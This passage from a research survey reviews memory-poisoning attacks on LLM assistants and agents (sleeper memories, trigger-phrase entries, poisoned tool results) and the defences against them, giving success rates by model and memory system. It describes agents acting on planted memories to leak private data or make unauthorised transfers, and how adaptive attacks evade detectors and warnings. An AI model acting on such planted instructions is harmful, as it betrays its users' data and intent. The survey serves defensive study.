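Pulipaka and colleagues call their attack *sleeper memory poisoning* because a false memory can go unused through many conversations before it affects one. The attacker only supplies a document, web page or similar material that the user asks an assistant to read. The attacker cannot see or edit the memory and takes no part in later conversations.

The researchers tested six models on 700 pairs, each consisting of a document and a false memory. In 500 pairs, the memory concerned the user's preferences, beliefs or circumstances. In the other 200, it was meant to make an agent do something harmful, such as sending private files to an outside address. The researchers used an automated search to produce one general attack text that they could combine with any false memory.

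The experiments also compared two ways of writing to memory. In one, the model saves memories itself, as ChatGPT does. In the other, a separate program called a memory manager processes the conversation afterwards and selects what to keep. The table gives the percentage of attempts that put the false memory in the store.

| Model | Preferences and beliefs, model writes | Preferences and beliefs, manager writes | Harmful actions, model writes | Harmful actions, manager writes |
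|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4 | 80.4 | 97.0 | 61.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8 | 75.0 | 91.5 | 46.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2 | 86.4 | 88.5 | 82.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0 | 78.8 | 81.0 | 65.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6 | 54.2 | 67.0 | 59.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2 | 13.6 | 6.5 | 5.5 |

The manager made the attack harder because it received only the user's question and the model's reply, so the false claim had to appear in the reply before the manager could save it. Across all six assistants, a manager running on Claude Haiku 4.5 saved the false memory in 24.3 percent of cases, compared with 63.8 percent for one running on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

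For the later stages, the researchers ran 400 tests in new conversations that did not contain the document. Half were ordinary chats of three to six turns, and half were tasks for an agent with files and tools in a simulated workplace built with the open-source agent OpenClaw. In each half, some requests were related to the false memory and others were not.

The false memory's effect depended more on whether it was related to the conversation or task than on which model was used. When a separate model chose which memories to retrieve, it picked the false one in 90 to 98 percent of related tests, but in at most 18 percent of unrelated ones. Once retrieved in a related conversation, the false memory influenced the answers in 42 percent (GPT-5.4) to 85 percent (DeepSeek) of tests. In related agent tasks, the agent carried out or attempted the harmful action in 60 percent of tests with Claude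 and 89 percent with Gemini. In unrelated conversations and tasks, neither rate exceeded 17 percent with any model. The researchers think models are most easily misled when a false memory looks like useful background to the request.

In these 400 tests, the researchers planted the false memories themselves, including ones that a model would have refused to save from a document. This lets them compare the later stages fairly, but it means Claude's 60 percent is not its chance of being compromised. When they ran the attack from start to finish on five of the models, it succeeded in 3 percent of related agent tasks for Claude and 60 to 66 percent for the others. In related chats, the success rate ranged from 41.0 percent for GPT-5.4 to 73.9 percent for Gemini. In unrelated tests, it was at most 5 percent.

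The stages need separate measurements because their results can differ. Memories intended to leak private data were among the hardest for the attacker to plant, probably because safety training makes models wary of them. But once one was in memory, every model acted on it more often than on memories meant to cause sabotage, hijack a system or spread an attack.

The retrieval method can also remove the protection of working on an unrelated task. Many memory systems always return the few closest matches, however irrelevant they are. With such a system, agents retrieved the harmful-action memories in at least 98 percent of unrelated tasks but usually ignored them.

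Most of these results come from reconstructions that the researchers built partly from leaked copies of the products' instructions. They found no built-in memory tool in the published copies of Gemini's instructions, so they supplied a simple one. GPT-5.5 wrote far fewer false memories in settings modelled on Claude and Gemini than in its own, so the surroundings clearly affect the result. In manual checks on the live websites, the attacks planted the intended memory in 24 of 25 attempts on ChatGPT, 24 of 25 on Claude and 22 of 25 on Kimi. The researchers chose these cases from attacks that had already worked, so the checks confirm that the writing stage can succeed in real products but don't measure how often it usually does.

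Pulipaka and colleagues also tried several mitigations. A short warning against saving memories from documents stopped every attack on Gemini but hardly affected GPT-5.4, which still saved 96.8 percent of the false preferences. A longer warning, refined by an automated search, cut the share saved to 6.2 percent or less in every model. When the researchers adapted the attack to this warning, Kimi's share rose from 6.2 to 64.6 percent. With the warnings in place, every model still saved a memory in at least 98.6 percent of cases when users directly asked it to.

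Using a separate model to scan each document first worked better. The best scanner, Gemma 4 26B, flagged almost every poisoned document and none of the clean ones. However, the test used 20 fixed attack templates and did not include attacks that adapt to the scanner.

### Memory that selects what to keep

In *MemPoison*, Wang and colleagues tested whether an attack could survive the selection and rewriting that had defeated *AgentPoison*. (A separate benchmark from July 2026 has the same name.) They built a personal assistant, a medical adviser and a financial analyst, each of which could use A-Mem, LangMem or Mem0 to store memories. All three memory systems use a language model to extract or restructure information before saving it.

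Each memory started with 2,000 genuine entries, and the attacker added one poisoned entry through a single message. The message paired a false claim with a trigger phrase and was worded so that the memory system would keep the two together. The researchers then asked each agent 100 questions containing the phrase and counted how often its answer followed the false claim.

The success rate was 91 to 95 percent with Mem0, 89 to 90 percent with A-Mem and 77 to 83 percent with LangMem. On ordinary questions without the phrase, the agents stayed within about four percentage points of their normal accuracy, so their owners would have had little reason to suspect an attack. The attack still succeeded in at least 90 percent of tests after 40 rounds of harmless conversation, during which the system merged, updated or deleted old entries.

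These figures are end-to-end rates, but only for questions that contain the phrase. The attacker could ask such a question, hide the phrase in a document that the victim asks about, or choose a phrase that the victim is likely to use. Each option adds a step that the 95 percent figure does not include.

The researchers also attacked Hermes Agent, a popular open-source agent with its own long-term memory, through its normal chat window. The attack always worked with Qwen3-max, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2.5. It succeeded in 71 percent of tests with GPT-5.4 and 12 percent with Claude Opus 4.6, which saved the poisoned entry in only 20 percent of cases.

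Yet the same Claude model followed the false claim in 88 percent of the laboratory tests, where a separate memory system wrote the memories and Claude only read them. Wang and colleagues conclude that safety training may protect a model better when it decides what to save than when it uses what is already saved. The two tests also used different agents and memory systems, so the difference in results may have other causes. But Claude Sonnet showed the same pattern in the sleeper experiments, where it refused to save most harmful instructions but followed most of those already in its memory when they fitted the task.

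Two mitigations did badly. The first was a filter that rejected entries to which a language model assigned low probability, since text tuned for an attack often reads strangely. At its strictest, the filter cut the attack's success rate to 40 percent, but it also discarded so many genuine entries that accuracy on ordinary questions fell to 71 percent. At its loosest, accuracy was 86 percent and the attack succeeded in 88 percent of tests. The second used a language model to rephrase every entry before it was stored and every question before the search. The attack still succeeded in 77 to 89 percent of tests.

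Both mitigations had completely stopped the older attack, *AgentPoison*. The filter did so at its strictest setting, and the rephrasing did so with each of the four models used to rephrase. A developer who tested only against *AgentPoison* would have thought both mitigations worked very well.

### Following one note through many sessions

*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark for comparing how different memory systems handle the same kind of attack over a long series of tasks. It formally models an agent's work as a sequence of sessions, each with one user request. The agent consults its memory before each session and updates it afterwards.

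The retrieval operator, ρ, stands for whatever the system does to find useful memories. For session *t*, it takes the memory left by the previous session and the new request, and returns some context for the agent:

context(t) = ρ(memory(t − 1), request(t))

The write operator, U, stands for whatever the system does to save what happened. It takes the old memory and a record of the session that has just ended, and produces the new memory:

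memory(t) = U(memory(t − 1), session(t))

The model does not specify how U or ρ works internally, so it can describe memory stored as a plain list of notes or as an elaborate network of facts. The attacker's only action is to add text to a single tool result, such as an email that the agent opens. Any influence on a later session must therefore have entered memory through U and left it through ρ.

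The benchmark also leaves retrieved memories out of the session record it gives to U. A poisoned note therefore spreads only if the agent repeats it in its own words or actions, or if the memory system works it into other notes.

*MemoryDojo* has 155 sequences of tasks. In 93, all the tasks come from one of four areas (office work, travel, banking or the messaging service Slack). Another 31 mix the four areas, and the last 31 repeat the mixed tasks after filling the memory with an average of 48 earlier conversations. The attacker's goals included an unwanted email, a small bank transfer and a recommendation for a particular hotel. The researchers tested five memory systems, mainly with the model GPT-5.6 Luna, and used an automated search to tailor the attack text to each one.

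The table shows results, in percent, for tailored text in sequences from a single area. "Retrieved" and "later tasks affected" are shares of all tasks after the attack, whether or not the poison had reached the memory.

| Memory system | Written | Retrieved | Acted on, if retrieved | Later tasks affected | Sequences affected at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM, linked notes | 97.9 | 93.4 | 47.1 | 44.0 | 71.0 |
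| Graphiti, a network of facts | 100.0 | 30.6 | 30.4 | 9.3 | 30.1 |
| Letta, several layers of memory | 95.7 | 72.2 | 64.1 | 46.3 | 50.5 |
| Mem0, extracted facts | 77.4 | 71.7 | 29.3 | 21.0 | 39.8 |
| Memora, facts linked to full records | 98.9 | 92.8 | 32.1 | 29.8 | 66.7 |

Before the tailoring, the attack affected 7.8 to 21.0 percent of later tasks. Tailoring changed Letta's results most at the action stage, where the rate rose from 23.6 to 64.1 percent. In Mem0, tailoring also helped the text get into memory.

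Graphiti resisted the attacks best, even though it always stored the poisoned content. It keeps a full record of each session but returns only short facts about how things are related, and these often left out the attacker's instruction. Mem0 did some of its filtering earlier, when it extracted facts from a session. Memora was more exposed because a harmless fact could lead the agent to the full record behind it, including the poisoned part.

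The systems can rank differently in the last two columns of the table. Letta had the highest share of affected tasks but only the third-highest share of affected sequences, because attacks on it tended either to fail or to influence most of the tasks that followed. For an unwanted bank transfer, the share of sequences may matter more, since the attack has to succeed only once.

Poison also spread from the original note to others. With tailored text, 37 to 63 percent of the tasks that retrieved any poison retrieved poisoned notes created or changed in later sessions. An owner who deleted only the original note might therefore leave the agent compromised.

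The attack was much less effective when the agents' memory was full of ordinary conversations. It affected at most 5.3 percent of later tasks, and none with Letta, which had been the most affected system in the mixed sequences. The 5.3 percent rate was with Memora, where the attack still succeeded at least once in 45.2 percent of the sequences.

The results depended on the model as well as the memory system. When GLM-5.3-Flash was tested with Letta and the same attack text, it received the poison in every later task but acted on it in only 15.1 percent of them. *MemoryDojo* tests no defences, so its main guidance for developers is its comparison of memory systems. That comparison doesn't identify a safe choice, because every system let the attack through in some sequences and the ranking changed with the model and the amount of history.

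### Why the results seem to disagree

The largest apparent conflict concerns Mem0. Wang and colleagues report success rates above 90 percent with it, whereas *MemoryDojo* reports that the attack affected 21.0 percent of later tasks. The main reason is probably that Wang and colleagues put the trigger phrase in every test question, so the search nearly always found the poisoned entry, even among thousands of others. The tasks in *MemoryDojo* contained no such phrase, so the search ranked the poisoned entry against other memories by ordinary relevance.

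The two experiments also used different models and different definitions of success. Wang and colleagues counted a false claim in an answer as success, whereas three of the four main goals in *MemoryDojo* required the agent to use a tool in a specific way. Nobody has changed these conditions one at a time, so the contribution of each is unknown.

The results for unrelated tasks conflict as well. *Zombie Agents* found that malicious entries filled almost half the retrieved context, while the memory selector used by Pulipaka and colleagues seldom chose a false memory for an unrelated request. Much of the difference comes from the number of copies. The *Zombie Agents* database contained about 240 copies of the attacker's text and returned 50 entries at a time. Pulipaka and colleagues used one false memory and a model that could reject it as irrelevant. A single exposure is more realistic for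 most assistants, so the lower rate is the better guide.

Summaries protected the agents in *Zombie Agents* but not those in *MemPoison*, where the attack was built to survive rewriting. The lower rates in *Zombie Agents* therefore show that summarising removes attacks that, like the one tested there, were not built to survive it. They provide little evidence about how well summarising works against an attacker who expects it.

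None of the experiments tested Claude Opus 5, which is more resistant. The Hermes Agent and sleeper experiments suggest that such a model would help most if it also controlled what entered the memory.

### Whether the later run has more power

Most of these experiments show that text from one run can persist and influence another, but the second run usually has the same tools and permissions as the first.

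| Experiment | What the attacker can reach | What the later run gains |
|---|---|---|
| *AgentPoison* | The memory database itself | No increase in privilege tested |
| MINJA | The agent's normal chat | No increase in privilege in the repeat tests |
| *MemoryGraft* | A document whose code the agent runs | The same powers, possibly on behalf of another user |
| *Zombie Agents* | Web pages the agent reads | The same tools |
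| Pulipaka and colleagues | Documents the user asks about | Files and tools, in the agent tasks |
| Wang and colleagues | A chat message, if users share the memory | The same powers, possibly on behalf of another user |
| *MemoryDojo* | One result from a tool | Sometimes different tools, in the mixed sequences |

The agent tasks of Pulipaka and colleagues come closest to showing a compromise reach an agent with more privileges. An assistant that read a document in a chat could save a memory, and an agent with access to files and tools could later act on it. But the researchers moved the memory into the simulated workplace themselves, and the assistant and agent belonged to the same user. The experiment doesn't address whether a real company's chat assistant would share a memory with its more powerful agent, which depends on the company's systems.

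In the mixed sequences of *MemoryDojo*, an agent might read the poisoned text while working in Slack and retrieve it while handling a bank account. The banking session could move money, so it is more dangerous than the Slack session. However, *MemoryDojo* groups its results by the subject of the task rather than by what each session was permitted to do.

None of these experiments directly tests whether shared memory carries compromise between agents with separate permissions. A direct test could use one agent that answers customers' emails and another that issues refunds. Researchers would poison only the first agent's input, then count unauthorised refunds with and without a shared memory. Results for related tasks suggest that the shared memory would be a serious risk, because two agents dealing with the same customers would constantly retrieve notes on the same subjects.

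## Experiments on defending agent memory

A defence can stop a poisoned note when the agent saves it, while it is stored, when the agent retrieves it, or just before the agent acts on it. Most published defences are filters, which classify notes by their content and can misclassify them. Others are rules that limit what material from an untrusted source may affect, whatever the material says. A rule does not have to detect an attack, but it also blocks harmless material from the same source.

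### Detectors made for prompt injection

In *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) tested whether existing prompt-injection detectors also keep poisoned content out of an agent's memory.

Dash and colleagues began by classifying how text gets into memory. An agent may save something because of an instruction in the text it is reading, or because it has standing instructions to keep useful information. It may also save a summary when a session ends or grows too long, or turn the steps of a finished task into a reusable procedure. They traced the attacks to nine weaknesses in models, prompts and system design. For example, models lose track of where a statement came from, developers give vague instructions to save anything relevant, and nothing checks a note after the agent decides to save it but before it is stored.

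Their benchmark has 3,240 attack cases of six types, set in seven kinds of work such as email, web browsing and running code. They tested the agents OpenClaw and Hermes, both running the model GPT-OSS-120B. After each session, they checked whether the attacker's instruction was in memory. They then made a related request in a new session and checked whether the agent followed the instruction. In the table, "followed" is a percentage of only the saved notes.

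| What the attacker supplies | OpenClaw, saved | OpenClaw, followed | Hermes, saved | Hermes, followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A direct command to save something | 18.3 | 44.2 | 42.7 | 86.3 |
| A command that depends on the user's reply | 67.9 | 13.8 | 76.0 | 92.8 |
| A claim repeated so that it survives summarising | 45.1 | 11.3 | 85.2 | 69.9 |
| A false fact that seems worth keeping | 8.3 | 5.9 | 64.5 | 42.1 |
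| A false record of a past success | 31.7 | 11.7 | 73.3 | 35.5 |
| A harmful step in a reusable procedure | not applicable | not applicable | 58.3 | 61.7 |

Multiplying the two rates for each attack and averaging the results gives an end-to-end rate of about 5 percent for OpenClaw and 43 percent for Hermes. Both agents used the same model, so the difference comes from how they use memory. Hermes saves more freely and loads its memory at the start of every session, whereas OpenClaw searches its memory only when it decides to. Saving and loading less is therefore a defence, though it presumably makes the agent less helpful on long projects, which the study did not measure.

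PromptArmor did best of the four detectors, flagging 67.7 percent of the attacks and only 1.0 percent of the harmless texts. PIGuard flagged 38.3 percent of the attacks, also with few false alarms. CommandSans flagged 52.3 percent of the attacks but also 45.0 percent of the harmless texts, and DataFilter flagged harmless texts more often than attacks.

All four detectors were much better at spotting attacks with telltale wording, such as a command to save something, than attacks that resembled ordinary information. PromptArmor detected 84.4 percent of the first kind and 42.5 percent of the second. Such a detector looks for text that tries to give the agent orders, so it can miss a false statement about company policy, which contains no orders.

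Adapting PromptArmor to memory attacks did not help, and Dash and colleagues conclude from this that the weakness is structural. That conclusion is a little too pessimistic, because retraining raised PIGuard's detection of the ordinary-looking attacks from 18.3 to 46.7 percent, although it still missed more than half.

*When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026) reports an even wider gap on its own set of attacks. PromptArmor caught 85 percent of the attacks written as orders but 6 percent of those written as polite requests or statements of fact. DataFilter caught no attacks of either kind.

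### Checks on the note itself

A check at the moment of saving can use more information than a detector, because it can compare the new note with what is already in memory. Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested twelve defences, most of which act at this point, in a benchmark called *MemPoison*. (It is unrelated to the attack of the same name by Wang and colleagues.)

The benchmark has 1,227 cases, which people reviewed by hand. Each contains some genuine background notes, one or more poisoned ones, and a later request that the poison should affect. The researchers ran the cases on ten models and three ways of organising memory. They counted an attack as successful if the final answer matched the attacker's aim. The cases fall into three groups:

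- In 353 direct cases, a single note is openly harmful.
- In 253 distributed cases, several notes look harmless separately but mislead the agent when it retrieves them together.
- In 621 dormant cases, a note has no effect until a particular situation arises, such as preparing a monthly report.

The table gives results in percent for six of the thirteen conditions.

| Defence | Correct answers without an attack | Direct attacks | Distributed attacks | Dormant attacks | All attacks |
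|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.4 | 45.4 | 51.7 | 76.7 | 62.6 |
| Novelty filter | 94.0 | 41.1 | 20.4 | 54.1 | 43.4 |
| Consistency check | 93.7 | 4.8 | 22.5 | 27.8 | 20.1 |
| Language model as judge | 93.8 | 12.1 | 22.4 | 19.2 | 17.8 |
| Lower ranking for less trusted sources | 94.0 | 43.7 | 17.0 | 71.8 | 52.4 |
| Novelty, consistency and ranking combined | 93.8 | 3.9 | 11.6 | 14.2 | 10.7 |

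The consistency check compares a new note with trusted notes on the same subject and rejects it if it seems to replace or contradict them, for example by giving a different web address. The check prevented about nine-tenths of the direct attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, but only slightly more than half of the distributed ones and less than two-thirds of the dormant ones. Gao and colleagues explain that a check at this stage must judge each note without knowing which other notes the agent will retrieve with it or what the user will ask.

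This explanation fits the distributed attacks better than the dormant ones. The judge, a small model called Qwen3-8B, cut dormant attacks by three-quarters, as much as it cut direct attacks. A dormant note often states the condition under which it applies, which a judge can notice. When an attacker spreads the harm over several notes, no single note has to contain anything suspicious.

Judging by the first column, these defences seem to have almost no drawbacks, but it doesn't measure how many genuine updates they reject. The consistency check could reject a customer's real change of address, because it contradicts an old note just as a false one does. The experiments didn't measure such rejections because the researchers wrote the background notes straight into memory, without the consistency or novelty checks, and the requests did not depend on later updates.

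Gao and colleagues show how large this hidden drawback can be by testing a control that rejects every new note. They gave the agent essential information in a legitimate update and then asked about it. With the control in place, attacks succeeded 3.7 percent of the time, but the agent answered only 2.2 percent of the requests correctly.

### Scoring a note's source and purpose

Torres and colleagues tested their defence, AM-Sentry, on a task that does depend on updates. They gave five memory agents a simulated working week of emails, meetings and calendar events, some of which changed earlier ones, for example by extending a deadline. They ran 16 scenarios, in which attacks arrived by email or calendar invitation, five times with each of four models. Without a defence, the agents saved the malicious content in about 98 percent of tests, and it altered their later behaviour in about 60 percent.

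AM-Sentry has three saving policies. The most lenient asks a language model whether the note will be useful. The middle policy has the model score four properties from 0 to 1: how identifiable the source is (*o*), how reliable the information is (*r*), how close the note is to an instruction (*t*), and how useful it will be (*u*). Ordinary code then calculates:

usefulness = 0.6*u* + 0.4*r*

danger = *t* × (1 − *o*)

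The policy saves the note if usefulness is above 0.4 and danger is below 0.6. An instruction scores 1.0 for *t* and an untrusted email scores 0.2 for *o*, so an instruction in such an email has a danger of 0.8 and is rejected. But contact details score only 0.1 for *t*, so their danger never exceeds 0.1, whoever sent them. This gap is serious because the researchers' main example of an attack is a false change to a colleague's email address. With this policy, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash still admitted about 70 percent or more of the poisoned notes.

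The strictest policy uses a seven-point checklist. It rejects a note at once if the note could redirect messages, leak information or permit unauthorised actions. Otherwise, it combines scores for sensitivity, source, contradictions, instructions, verifiability and likely use. A second model then checks for signs that the note manipulated the first model. With the three stronger models, this policy admitted an average of 15 percent of the poisoned notes. Llama 3.1 8B applied the checklist poorly and admitted 77 percent.

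AM-Sentry checks notes again when the agent retrieves them. A model drops notes that are irrelevant to the request, contain instructions or unverifiable claims from an untrusted source, or contradict trusted information. When this check was combined with the strictest policy, the attack altered the agent's behaviour in less than 12 percent of tests with the stronger models and in about 20 percent with Llama.

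Usefulness fell only slightly. For the agent the researchers discuss in most detail, a score comparing its answers with the correct ones, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by at most 0.04. The agent also chose the right tools about as often as before. The tests included changed deadlines and meetings, so these results are better evidence of a small loss in usefulness than the first column of the previous table. Still, the week was invented, and Torres and colleagues say they chose the weights in their formulas by intuition.

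### Finding and removing poison already in memory

Most defences check a note only when the agent saves it, according to *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026). The paper recommends borrowing safeguards from databases, including expiry dates, version history and a way to restore earlier versions. It also warns that a tamper-evident format can reveal whether someone has altered a note, but not whether the note is harmful.

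Deletion works well if the owner knows what to delete. Gao and colleagues removed the poisoned notes from memory and repeated the requests that the agents had answered wrongly, and between 90 and 96 percent of the answers became correct. But the researchers had planted the notes themselves, so they knew where they were. An owner would have to find the poisoned notes and any later notes derived from them, and *MemoryDojo* found that such derived notes are common.

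A record of where each note came from would help with that search. *MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) signs every note and records which retrieved notes influenced each new one. It uses this record mainly to stop sensitive actions that rely on a note with an untrusted ancestor. In Ouyang and Hou's tests, it stopped every attack in three sets and added less than a millisecond to each memory operation. The tests used a deterministic simulation to isolate the mechanism, so they show that the rule works when the recorded links are right. They don't show whether the system can reliably tell which notes influenced a real model's output, which is a harder problem.

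### Comparing notes when the agent retrieves them

At retrieval, a defence knows what the user has asked and which notes the agent will see together. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *A-MemGuard*, use this to look for the odd one out:

1. The agent retrieves several notes related to the request, normally four.
2. For each note, the model works out separately how it would handle the request with that note as a guide.
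3. The system compares these lines of reasoning and discards any note whose reasoning differs too much from the rest.
4. It stores the rejected reasoning as a "lesson" in a separate memory.
5. Before acting, the agent compares its plan with the lessons and revises the plan if it resembles a past mistake.

*A-MemGuard* reports cutting attack success by more than 95 percent, but that figure does not measure end-to-end success. In tests of *AgentPoison* on an agent that handles health records, success at the retrieval stage fell from 100 percent to about 2 percent or less, while end-to-end success fell from 100 percent to between 6 and 36 percent, depending on the model and search method. The improvement was smaller on general-knowledge questions, from 28–54 percent to 18–43 percent. Success for MINJA, an attack that works through ordinary conversation, fell from about 67 percent to about 25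 percent.

The effect on normal work was uneven. Accuracy on health records fell by up to 11.7 percentage points, though it rose slightly in one configuration. Accuracy on the general-knowledge questions rose in three of four configurations, perhaps because the comparison also removes unhelpful notes. All these tests used GPT-4o-mini or a small Llama model, both of which are now old.

*A-MemGuard* depends on honest notes outnumbering poisoned ones. When Wei and colleagues retrieved eight notes instead of two, the attack's end-to-end success on health records fell from 42 to 4 percent. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026) reports that the method fails when an attacker floods the memory with forged notes that agree with each other. If the agent retrieves only one note, there is nothing to compare it with, and the adapted version in *MemForm* (2026) skips the check. Torres and colleagues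 add that the method does not suit memories that hold plain facts, since a telephone number contains no reasoning to compare.

Two other defences use more than the text of the notes. Deshmukh and Das, in *MemShield*, check the data attached to a group of retrieved notes for traces left by coordinated attacks. A defence in Gao and colleagues' benchmark ranks notes from less trusted sources lower, so fewer of them are among the three the agent sees. It cut distributed attacks from 51.7 to 17.0 percent, since these fail if a single piece is missing, but barely affected dormant attacks, which need only one note.

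### Labels that outlast the session

The defences so far mostly depend on a model or a formula judging content correctly. Information-flow designs avoid this by labelling data with its source and checking the labels before the agent acts. CaMeL (Google and ETH Zurich, 2025) and FIDES (Microsoft, 2025) are two well-known examples. CaMeL turns the user's request into a program before the agent reads untrusted material, then tracks where each value in the program came from. FIDES labels the data an agent reads and uses the labels to decide which actions the agent may take.

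Both teams tested their designs on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an attack must take effect within one session, so the tests did not cover a poisoned note that returns in a later session without its label. Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, built a stand-in modelled on the two designs, which assumed that memory was clean, and reports that poisoned memory defeated it. This is a gap in the designs' coverage rather than a flaw in their principle, because a system can store the label with the note.

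Keeping the label attached is difficult because agents rewrite what they read. A note in the agent's own words looks like the agent's own work, even if the content came from a stranger's web page. Louck calls this *laundering*. A trusted tool can also launder content by repeating it, and an attacker can plant several copies so that they seem to confirm each other.

Louck's design, TMA-NM, records the source of each note when the agent saves it. It works out the source from the channel the material arrived through and ignores anything the text claims about itself. Whatever the agent derives from untrusted material stays untrusted, as in Biba's model. Before a consequential action, such as a payment, the system applies a fixed procedure:

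1. It identifies the detail that matters, such as the payee.
2. If no untrusted note led the agent to that detail, it allows the action.
3. If one did, it allows the action only when at least two independent trusted sources confirm the detail, or when the user has approved this exact action.
4. Otherwise it refuses.

Across eight models, laundering succeeded against other defences in up to 68 percent of tests and never against TMA-NM. Louck also had a computer check all 3,270 reachable states of a small formal model with three notes and at most two sessions. The guarantee depends on correct labels, so an attacker who took over a trusted tool would defeat much of it. It also covers only actions, so a false note can still distort an answer, although the system tells the user where the note came from.

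Louck reports no loss of legitimate work, but trusted sources could confirm any outside information that the legitimate tasks relied on. A small business may have no second source for a new supplier's bank details, so its agent would have to ask the user each time.

*PerMIT* (2026) relies on the user more directly. An untrusted note can become trusted only if the system shows the user the note's exact text and the user confirms it. The model that plans the agent's work sees only a placeholder for untrusted text, as in the pattern Willison proposed. The protection depends on how carefully the user reads a note before confirming it.

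*AgentKernel* (2026) labels each note and keeps every agent's memory private unless someone explicitly shares it. By default, an agent that answers strangers' emails therefore could not reach the memory of an agent with different permissions, such as one that issues refunds. The design also marks retrieved notes as data that the agent must not treat as instructions. The mark alone is weaker protection than private memory, because a model can still follow instructions in a marked note.

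### The price of security

Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2026) give the best figures on the drawbacks of such rules in *Trojan Hippo Bench*. They built an email assistant with long-term memory and sent it one malicious email. The assistant then worked through 100 harmless sessions before the user mentioned something private, such as their health or taxes. The attack succeeded if the assistant sent that information to the attacker.

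The researchers also measured how well the assistant performed seven kinds of ordinary task with each defence in place. The table shows the results, in percent, for Gemini 3.1 Pro with a memory that stores pieces of past conversations and retrieves the eight closest matches.

| Defence | Attack success | Average task success | What the assistant lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85 | 99 | Nothing |
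| Save only the user's own messages | 5 | 89 | Most recall of its own earlier suggestions |
| Save nothing after reading the inbox | 5 | 71 | All recall of sessions in which it read email |
| Limit each note to 80 characters | 30 | 89 | A little on various tasks |
| Label notes, and block sending after any untrusted input | 0 | 71 | Replies in sessions that involved the inbox |

The last rule applies a form of Biba's low-water-mark policy across sessions. Once the assistant has read the inbox or retrieved a note marked as untrusted, it can't send anything for the rest of that session, and it marks every note it saves as untrusted. Das and colleagues prove that the rule stops the attack as long as no untrusted content reaches memory unmarked.

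The 71 percent average combines five kinds of task that the assistant did about as well as before with two that it failed completely, both of which required sending a reply. This would not matter to someone who uses the assistant only to search and summarise email. It would make the assistant nearly useless to someone who wants it to answer email, unless they approve or send each reply themselves. The rule against saving has the same average but better suits this second user, because the assistant can still reply, although it remembers nothing from those sessions.

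Saving only the user's own messages looks like the best trade-off in this table. The attack still succeeded 5 percent of the time, but memory may not be the cause, since the attack succeeded equally often against an assistant without memory. The researchers could not apply this rule to a memory that the agent edits with its own tool, which is how ChatGPT's saved memories work.

It is harder to predict which useful memories a filter will lose than which a rule will, because the owner can list in advance the tasks a rule will block. AM-Sentry, a filter, let some attacks through but kept nearly all of the agents' usefulness. It can also accept a stranger's genuine change of meeting time, which a rule against saving would discard. But a filter that uses a weak model may throw out good notes and keep bad ones, as happened with Llama.

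### Attackers who know the defence

The results for filters and rules are hard to compare directly because the studies put different amounts of effort into their attacks. Das and colleagues tuned a separate attack for each combination of private topic, memory system and defence, using up to 40 rounds of automated improvement, and then tested it on new cases. This tuning weakened the 80-character limit most. With a memory that the agent edits itself, the attack succeeded in 85 percent of tests with or without the limit. Louck tested TMA-NM against an attacker who knew how it worked and forged confirmations to deceive it, but the attack failed.

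Torres and colleagues state that their attackers did not know about AM-Sentry. Gao and colleagues fixed their cases in advance and used the same ones against every defence. Dash and colleagues also used a fixed set, and Wei and colleagues used attacks published by others before *A-MemGuard* existed. The low attack success rates in these four studies are therefore closer to a best case for the defender, since attackers who adapt to a defence may succeed more often. For example, when Pulipaka and colleagues adapted their attack to one of the warnings they tested, that warning protected one model far less.

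Rewording a note helps an attacker less when the defence ignores wording. The attacker would have to find a route that the system labels wrongly or not at all, and memory shared by several agents may contain such routes. Louck leaves shared memory out of scope. Gao and colleagues include 233 cases in which the poison arrives in a message from another agent, and without a defence these attacks succeeded about as often as those that came through tools. But they did not give the two agents different permissions, so they did not test whether a defence would stop a compromise from reaching a more privileged agent.

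## Isolation built into build and agent platforms

A project can filter what its own agent remembers, but the platform that runs the agent decides which credentials each run receives. In 2026, GitHub changed several of its rules for making that decision and released a system for running agents that sorts their input and memory by trust. Most of the evidence about these controls comes from GitHub's own documentation and change notices, which don't measure how well the controls work.

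### Read-only caches for runs that outsiders can start

Until 26 June 2026, every GitHub Actions run received a credential that could both read and write the build cache. According to GitHub, a run now gets a read-only credential if it meets two conditions:

1. Someone other than a collaborator on the repository can trigger the event that starts the run.
2. The run takes its context and its cache scope from the default branch.

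Runs started by an ordinary pull request or a published release keep write access, because they have cache scopes of their own.

Seven events on the default branch keep write access because they don't meet the first condition.

| Event | What starts the run |
|---|---|
| `push` | Someone adds code to the repository |
| `schedule` | A set time arrives |
| `workflow_dispatch` | Someone with write access starts the workflow by hand |
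| `repository_dispatch` | A program with write access sends a signal |
| `delete` | Someone deletes a branch or tag |
| `registry_package` | Someone publishes or updates a package in the project's GitHub registry |
| `page_build` | GitHub builds the project's website |

When GitHub refuses a cache write, the job logs a warning and continues. It can still load files from the cache. A project that relied on such a job to fill the cache now needs a separate workflow to fill it, triggered by an event such as `push`.

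GitHub classifies a run by who can start it, which doesn't always indicate whose text it handles. A triage agent that runs on a nightly schedule keeps write access even if it reads every bug report that strangers filed that day. Scheduled triage is normal. GitHub's *Weekly Update* of 30 March 2026 describes one of the company's own triage agents running both when a new issue arrives and in a Monday sweep. That agent runs in GitHub's isolated system for agents, but other projects may run theirs without such protection. trackr.live likewise warns that a trusted workflow can still poison the cache if an attacker can influence its input.

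The change applies to github.com and to GitHub with Data Residency, a version for customers who need their data kept in a particular region. According to trackr.live, the change may be missing from GitHub Enterprise Server, which organisations install on their own machines.

Read-only access also does not keep a cache's contents secret. Sultan (2026), in *What a GitHub Actions Cache Can Expose to Anyone*, warns that a cache can reveal credentials to people who open pull requests from forks. Lampson studied this kind of leak. A project can avoid it by keeping secrets out of the cache.

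### A cache setting for each job

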